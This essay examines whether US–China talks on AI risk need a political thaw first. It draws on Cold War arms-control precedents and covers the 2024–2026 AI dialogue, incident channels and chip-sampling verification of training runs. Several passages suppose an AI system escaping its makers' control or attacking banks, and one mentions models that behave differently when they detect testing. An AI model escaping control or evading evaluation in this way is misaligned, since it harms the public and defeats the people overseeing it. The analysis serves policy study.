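Historians' labels for good and bad periods are rough, so some political scientists use event data, scoring each reported action of one government toward another on a scale from hostile to friendly. The results do not always match the usual dates for these periods. Schrodt reports in *Event Data* that scores declined after Nixon resigned in 1974 and by 1976 had returned to their level after the Cuban missile crisis. On that measure, much of the improvement of the early 1970s had disappeared three years before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

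Osgood's strategy of small conciliatory steps can work only if governments return friendly acts, and much of this research tests whether they do. Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, analyzed three sets of event data on the United States, the Soviet Union and China from the late 1940s to the late 1980s. They used vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each government's behavior from its own recent actions and those of the other two. They found that the three governments reciprocated, though habit also explained much of their behavior, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back." The initiatives they examined included goodwill gestures that Johnson made in October 1966, while negotiators were working out the main articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ward and Rajmaira (1992), in *Reciprocity and Norms in U.S.-Soviet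 Foreign Policy*, found that US–Soviet cooperation increased after 1985, while hostility leveled off.

The wider evidence on reciprocity is mixed, according to *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon 2010). In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments of a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other. "Tit for tat," which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, won both. Scholars have had more trouble showing that governments behave this way. One possible reason is that governments ignore minor hostile acts. *The Limits of Reciprocity* (Lebovic 2003) used event data to estimate how much conflict each superpower would tolerate before it was likely to retaliate. Such a threshold would help explain why the superpowers kept to some agreements through the U-2 incident and the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

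The event-data studies measure tension, but they mostly examine what raises or lowers it, not whether it prevents agreements. Risse (2024) comes closer in *External threats and state support for arms control*, which uses votes on 1,178 UN General Assembly resolutions to test whether countries involved in disputes or rivalries gave arms control less support. He found no significant effect. He suggests either that there is no connection or that two effects cancel out, because a country with a dangerous rival has more to fear from limits on its own weapons and more to gain from limits on its rival's. The first effect fits Gray's argument and the second fits Schelling's. But voting for a resolution is much easier than accepting a treaty, and most countries in the data are not great powers.

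None of these studies measures how much tension itself lowers the chance of an agreement between great powers. Doing so would require a list of failed attempts as well as successes, and a measure of tension that excludes the negotiations being studied, because talks and treaties normally count as friendly acts in event data. Even then, something else could cause both the thaw and the agreement. Clary finds in *The politics of peace* that economic crises encourage leaders to conciliate rivals unless other people in government can block them. Such a crisis might lead a government to seek better relations and lower military spending at the same time.

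### Other explanations of success

Low stakes and easy verification help explain which agreements rivals can make and keep. A recent scare, a common opponent or a trusted go-between is more useful for explaining their timing.

Low stakes fit Antarctica, smallpox and the ozone layer very well, but they do not guarantee cooperation. The climate talks of 2022 required neither government to give up anything important, which also made the talks easy to sacrifice. Low stakes are also unnecessary if each side thinks an agreement favors it. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. His main example is the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles. The test ban also fits, because American and Soviet officials could each point to a lead that it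 preserved.

Easy verification best explains why some agreements lasted, but it does little to explain when they were reached. American instruments could detect Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere long before Khrushchev accepted a ban on them.

Frightening events have not reliably led to agreements. The missile crisis of 1962 and the war scares of 1983 preceded agreements, but the destruction of Hiroshima came less than a year before the failed talks on atomic energy, and the Berlin crisis of 1961 came before a new round of nuclear tests. COVID-19 frightened both Washington and Beijing but did not lead them to cooperate. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* warns that the longer countries have nuclear weapons without using them, the harder it will be to produce the concern that motivated Cold War negotiators.

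A common opponent helps only when both rivals want to restrain it. The prospect of a West German bomb moved Washington and Moscow toward the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Kennedy's fear of a Chinese one increased his interest in a test ban. But by 2026 China's growing arsenal worried Washington much more than Moscow, so the United States had become less willing to accept limits on its own forces.

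International bodies and scientists have worked well as go-betweens when both sides accepted them as neutral. The WHO gave the superpowers a way to share credit for eradicating smallpox, and the scientists of the Geophysical Year gave diplomats a reason to talk about Antarctica. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, Washington and Beijing fought over the WHO itself. Coe and Vaynman see a similar weakness in using a third party to inspect weapons. In principle, it could report only whether a country was complying, which would remove the trade-off between transparency and security. But the UN inspectors in Iraq were meant to play this role, and American intelligence reportedly used them to spy.

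## US–China talks on AI and whether they need a thaw first

The United States and China are now each other's main rival, and since 2024 their governments have held talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some people fear that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon, attack power grids and banks, or escape its makers' control. In 2022, Sears counted AI among his six failures of cooperation. The official talks began later, so they offer new evidence for testing his theory.

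### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Analysts at Fudan University trace the talks to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco. The only formal session under Biden was in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials said afterward that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials said they had protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government announced an agreement.

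Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement required little of the United States, which had adopted the same policy for its own forces in 2022, and neither side offered a way to check the other's compliance.

In 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, the United States and China raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent. That October, Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI or Taiwan. Two days after its release, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on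 AI, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had already mentioned the dialogue, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026), so the two governments' accounts differed in emphasis but did not contradict each other.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. But the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue" and promised it "in" November.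 Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese government still used "AI" in its own list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

More importantly, nobody has said publicly which incidents the channel is for. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what each government would tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

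The US and Chinese accounts differ most over Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on November 19 during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told an interviewer that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does not mention this agreement. It attributes to Xi alone the view that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and reports that Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence."

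Bessent also changed his wording during the interview, later speaking only of "major" military actions, which could leave a government free to let AI decide on smaller ones, such as shooting down a drone. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is a weaker commitment than the Lima statement, which covered a single decision and appeared in both governments' accounts.

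| AI talks | Trade and technology | Taiwan and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Biden announces a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars the same day. | Chinese forces hold large exercises around Taiwan nine days later. |
| Lima, November 2024 | Washington tightens its chip export controls 16 days later. | China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July over American arms sales to Taiwan. |
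| Beijing, May 2026 | The trade truce holds. The White House has accused Chinese entities of stealing technology on an "industrial scale," and Beijing has blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI product. | Xi warns Trump about Taiwan. |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both governments endorse tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. | The two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. |
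| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Washington had tightened chip controls again three days earlier. | By the Chinese account, Trump says the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. |

### A thaw inside a rivalry

Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He expected a fourth meeting in Miami in December. In Shenzhen, the presidents held hands and briefly hugged (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The easing has already lasted longer than the thaws of 1959 and 1963. It is also deliberate, since the two governments have agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability."

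The United States and China do not mean the same thing by "strategic stability." Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the outcome of the May summit a "mutually useful ambiguity." She warns that the new stability could restrain the rivalry, conceal it, or become a bargain made without consulting the other countries it affects. Beijing appears to want to extend the trade truce and gain time, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*. It wants to prevent new tariffs and export controls, and to encourage Washington to restrain Taiwan.

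Meanwhile, competition over technology has intensified. Companies build advanced AI on specialized chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the best ones. The most advanced chip that China may buy under license is the H200, which Reuters describes as Nvidia's second tier. The controls that Washington announced just before the Shenzhen summit also cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The trade talks at the summit produced no changes in tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

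China's nuclear forces are growing too. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen at the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders, but the Associated Press wondered whether it would become "a quickly forgotten photo op" (BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026)).

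The United States and China are therefore still rivals in late 2026, but their relations are thawing. The thaw could become détente if it lasts and the two governments settle some of their disputes. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, analysts already speak of a "fragile" détente and expect the chip controls and the unfinished tariff deal to test it.

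The order of events partly supports both sides of the argument about détente. The Lima statement came four months after Beijing broke off nuclear arms control talks, so it did not depend on a general easing of tensions. The 2026 dialogue came only after more than six months of truce. But the two governments had held a similar dialogue in 2024 without a truce, although the San Francisco meeting had produced a smaller thaw. Better relations may have revived the talks without being necessary for them. Every step so far has required very little of either government, so none shows whether the two could accept real limits.

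Officials' statements reflect both of Sears's competing accounts of danger. Trump told Xi in September that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report on the White House announcement (2026). Xi said they should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Yet in June Bessent had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" to America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

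Bessent also led the effort to create the incident channel, so he holds both accounts, as Reagan did. His remarks suggest he ranks the national danger higher. After Shenzhen, he said an American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. These are public statements, and private records may later show something different.

### Whether narrow deals are enough

Robert Wright, an American author, accepts in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* (July 2026) that hostile governments can make narrow deals without détente, as Washington and Moscow did. But he argues that such "surgical" cooperation will not keep either country safe as AI advances. Threats from AI cross borders easily, he says, so the two governments will have to coordinate their policies in more and more detail. He wants them to do this amid deep economic, cultural and scientific contact, so that people in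 each country learn informally what the other is doing. This "organic transparency," as he calls it, would supplement formal inspection.

American doctors worked with Soviet ones on the smallpox campaign for more than a decade without discovering the Soviet smallpox weapon. Contact between scientists reveals mostly what their governments allow them to discuss. China is more open to foreign business than the Soviet Union was, and Chinese AI companies publish much of their research. Informal contact would therefore probably reveal more today, but it would still be a poor way to find a secret military project.

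Others favor limited cooperation while the competition continues, including Knight and Singer and two American specialists on China, Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan. A Carnegie Endowment article of May 2026 warns against trading for a broad détente. One reason for such a warning is that linking AI safety to other issues gives each side more ways to use it as leverage, as Beijing did with the climate talks in 2022. The AI talks have so far continued despite new chip controls, accusations of theft and a spying scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, which suggests that the two governments can keep some subjects separate when they want to.

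Wright and the supporters of limited deals disagree mostly about how much cooperation AI will require. If the main dangers are misunderstandings and accidents, a warning channel, shared testing methods and a few promises about weapons may be enough. Rivals made comparable agreements in 1963 after only a few weeks of thaw. If safety requires both countries to slow their most advanced work and admit inspectors to data centers, the closest precedent is the 1987 missile treaty, which followed two years of clearly improving relations.

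Other proposals, such as that of Peter Salib, an American law professor, rely more on leverage than on goodwill. Washington's most obvious leverage is its chip controls, which it could offer to relax in return for limits it can verify. But this advantage may not last. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind." If he is right, Washington has time to bargain but may feel little need to. Baruch and his advisers also felt little need to bargain in 1946, three years before the first Soviet nuclear test.

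Martin and Kelly rely on countries' self-interest. The ozone treaty is the best precedent, because each country gained from cutting its own use of CFCs whatever the others did. A government has similar reasons to keep control of its own AI systems. The Chinese Communist Party has little wish to share power with an AI system, so it may adopt some safeguards without a treaty. Self-interest is less reliable when a safeguard slows a country's AI development, because other countries then get much of the benefit.

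Jeremie Harris, a Canadian analyst known as a hawk on China, has come to think that a treaty may be necessary. In 2026 the Trump administration kept two powerful models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, off the market while it assessed their risks. According to Wright's summary, Harris considers such caution reasonable but worries that China will use the delay to catch up. He sees two ways to prevent this: an "enforceable and verifiable" treaty, or disrupting China's AI industry by means short of open war. Like Schelling, he argues for cooperation out of fear of the rival, so his case does not depend on better relations. He admits that verifying a treaty would be "very hard."

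### Cheating and the decisive lead

Skeptics expect China to sign an agreement and break it. They can cite the understanding of September 2015, in which Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would use cyberattacks to steal companies' secrets for the benefit of its own firms. Security researchers reported far fewer Chinese intrusions over the following year. By late 2018, after the two countries had begun a trade war, American officials said China was violating the promise. Gray's followers would predict a pattern much like this, with an agreement holding while relations were fairly good and then failing. But the agreement also had no inspectors, so its failure supports the case for verification as much as the case against trusting China. Chinese officials can make a similar complaint about the United States, since Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018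 although inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a US–China treaty on AI would be unstable. He expects AI systems to begin improving themselves so quickly that a lead of a few months could become permanent military superiority. Any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it, he argues, will also recognize this advantage. Each side could break out of a treaty quickly and would fear that the other was about to.

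Coe and Vaynman's model makes the objection more precise. In the earlier example of a slow weapon worth 100 to the government that built it, the rival had to notice at least 22 percent of unsuccessful secret attempts to deter cheating. If a decisive lead in AI is worth 300 and the rewards for compliance stay at 20, even noticing every unsuccessful attempt would not be enough. If the rewards doubled to 40, the rival would have to notice 61 percent.

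This calculation assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If a government believes that a system it develops in a hurry has a chance r of escaping its control, and that losing control would be as bad as victory would be good, the prize is worth 300(1 − 2r). If r is one in ten, the prize is worth 240, and with rewards of 20 the rival must still notice every unsuccessful attempt. If r is one in three, the prize falls to 100, and noticing 22 percent of them is again enough. Sagan's argument about nuclear winter was similar, because he argued that even a successful attack would endanger the attacker. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether leaders think they could control the system they are racing to build.

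Gideon Futerman used Sears's theory to answer Aschenbrenner in a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that Aschenbrenner was promoting national securitization while claiming only to describe the world. In his view, if influential people persuade Washington that it must win a race for superintelligence, they make the race more likely and mutual restraint harder. Futerman wanted people to treat AI as a threat to humanity instead.

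Futerman is right that confident predictions of an arms race can be dangerous. A false belief of this kind seems to have increased Soviet anthrax production. But he does not show that changing how Americans talk about AI would change what China does. Sears himself thought the balance of power and domestic politics mattered along with beliefs. Beliefs would also have to change in both governments, because a government that changed its mind alone would still face a rival that wanted to win.

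### How AI differs from the Cold War cases

AI is close to the center of the US–China rivalry, unlike smallpox and the ozone layer, which had nothing to do with the contest between the Cold War superpowers. Both governments expect AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. But nuclear weapons were just as central to the Cold War, and the superpowers still agreed on the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The equivalents for AI would be rules on its use in nuclear launch decisions, warnings about accidents, and joint efforts to keep dangerous systems from terrorists. Like the test ban, such agreements would not restrict the main competition, so they could achieve their aims while it continued.

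Governments owned the bombs and missiles of the Cold War, but private companies build most advanced AI. A government that signs an AI treaty would be promising to control firms with their own plans, investors and lobbyists. This obstacle is smaller than it seems, because governments that joined the ozone treaty made similar promises about chemical companies. The Trump administration also showed in 2026 that it could keep models off the market, and Beijing showed that it could stop Meta's purchase. A harder problem is that some companies, including several in China, publish their models for anyone to download. No government can recall a published model, so a later agreement could cover only later models.

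The military and civil uses of AI are hard to separate. A system that finds software flaws for engineers to repair also finds them for attackers. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants faced this problem with uranium, as did the negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention with vaccine plants. One solution is to restrict particular uses rather than the technology itself, as Biden and Xi did in Lima. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective on further steps of this kind.

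Restrictions on how AI is used are nearly impossible to verify. A government could show inspectors a launch procedure that includes a human officer and change the software the next day. The Lima promise may last anyway, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war. That reasoning does not apply to ordinary combat, where speed matters. Suppose AI-controlled drones win 70 percent of their fights when nobody has to approve each shot, and 40 percent when somebody does. A commander who keeps a promise to require approval then gives up a large advantage if the enemy breaks it. The Shenzhen understanding lacks verification, and will need it more as it covers more military decisions.

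### Checking an AI agreement

AI training is harder to monitor from far away than a nuclear test in the atmosphere. During training, chips adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. This produces mainly heat, so a permitted training run and a forbidden one can look identical from outside the building. The finished model is also easy to hide, since one with a trillion numbers at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on a single storage drive.

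Training the most advanced AI models requires huge numbers of chips, and few companies can make the best ones. The data centers are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could therefore track chips, much as the international atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have tracked uranium. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, proposes a detailed scheme. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a random sample of chips matched it. Inspectors could also repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record was genuine. Governments would have to track chip sales too, so that nobody could build a secret data center.

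Sampling works well against large violations. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors sample 60 chips at random and can tell what each one has been used for, they have about a 95 percent chance of catching the run. If the country uses only 1,000 chips, their chance falls to 45 percent.

Progress in AI makes the inspectors' job harder every year. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 5,000 chips today would need only 625 in two years, and the same 60 samples would catch it 31 percent of the time. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would use less than one megawatt, which an ordinary factory could hide. An agreement would have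 to lower its limits and add inspections over time, or it would slow only the largest projects.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security also applies to AI. Inspectors who examine a training run might learn commercial secrets or military plans. Engineers could reduce the problem with a device that reports only whether a run complies, like the missile sensor that American officials devised for the 1987 treaty. But both governments would have to trust the device, and neither is likely to trust hardware from the other. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in chips it was selling to China. Nvidia denied having built any.

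Limits on AI are therefore harder to verify than the test ban but probably easier than limits on biological weapons, at least while advanced training needs large data centers. Governments would still have to make a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, as they did when test-ban negotiators argued over three inspections or seven. Better relations could make each side more willing to admit inspectors, but would not make a hidden data center easier to find.

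### Cooperation that gives little away

Rivals can share some safety measures without helping each other compete. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, an American official publicly described the locks that prevented unauthorized people from firing US nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones. The United States would be safer if Soviet officers could not launch a missile without permission, and the locks would not improve the missiles themselves.

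Ben Bucknall and colleagues looked for similar opportunities in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered the risk that joint research would expose sensitive information or advance a rival's capabilities, and thought research on verification and shared technical protocols was the most suitable. Both governments would have to trust a verification tool before they could use it, so each has a reason to let the other examine its design. Engineers could also begin this work before diplomats agree on what to verify. American research on earthquakes helped the test ban talks in a similar way.

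Bessent said in his November speech that he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. General methods, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, would help both countries and reveal little. But a detailed test of whether a model can help design a virus could itself guide someone who wanted to design one. The two governments could share the general methods and keep the dangerous test questions secret.

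The incident channel requires even less trust, and the 1963 hotline is a precedent. Its value would depend on when governments used it. Suppose an AI system in China attacks American banks, and Washington thinks it equally likely that Beijing ordered the attack or lost control of the system. A denial afterward would be weak evidence, since a guilty government would also deny it. A warning sent before the Americans noticed the attack would be better evidence that Beijing hadn't ordered it. If a government that had lost control would send such a warning 80 percent of the time, and a deliberate attacker only 10 percent of the time, the warning should lower Washington's estimate that the attack was deliberate from 50 percent to 11 percent.

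Such a warning would also expose an embarrassing failure and perhaps a secret program. The Soviet government lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk for this reason. American officials might also hesitate if the escaped system belonged to a military laboratory. The two governments would be more likely to use the channel if they agreed beforehand which incidents to report, held regular exercises, and promised not to treat an honest warning as an admission of guilt.
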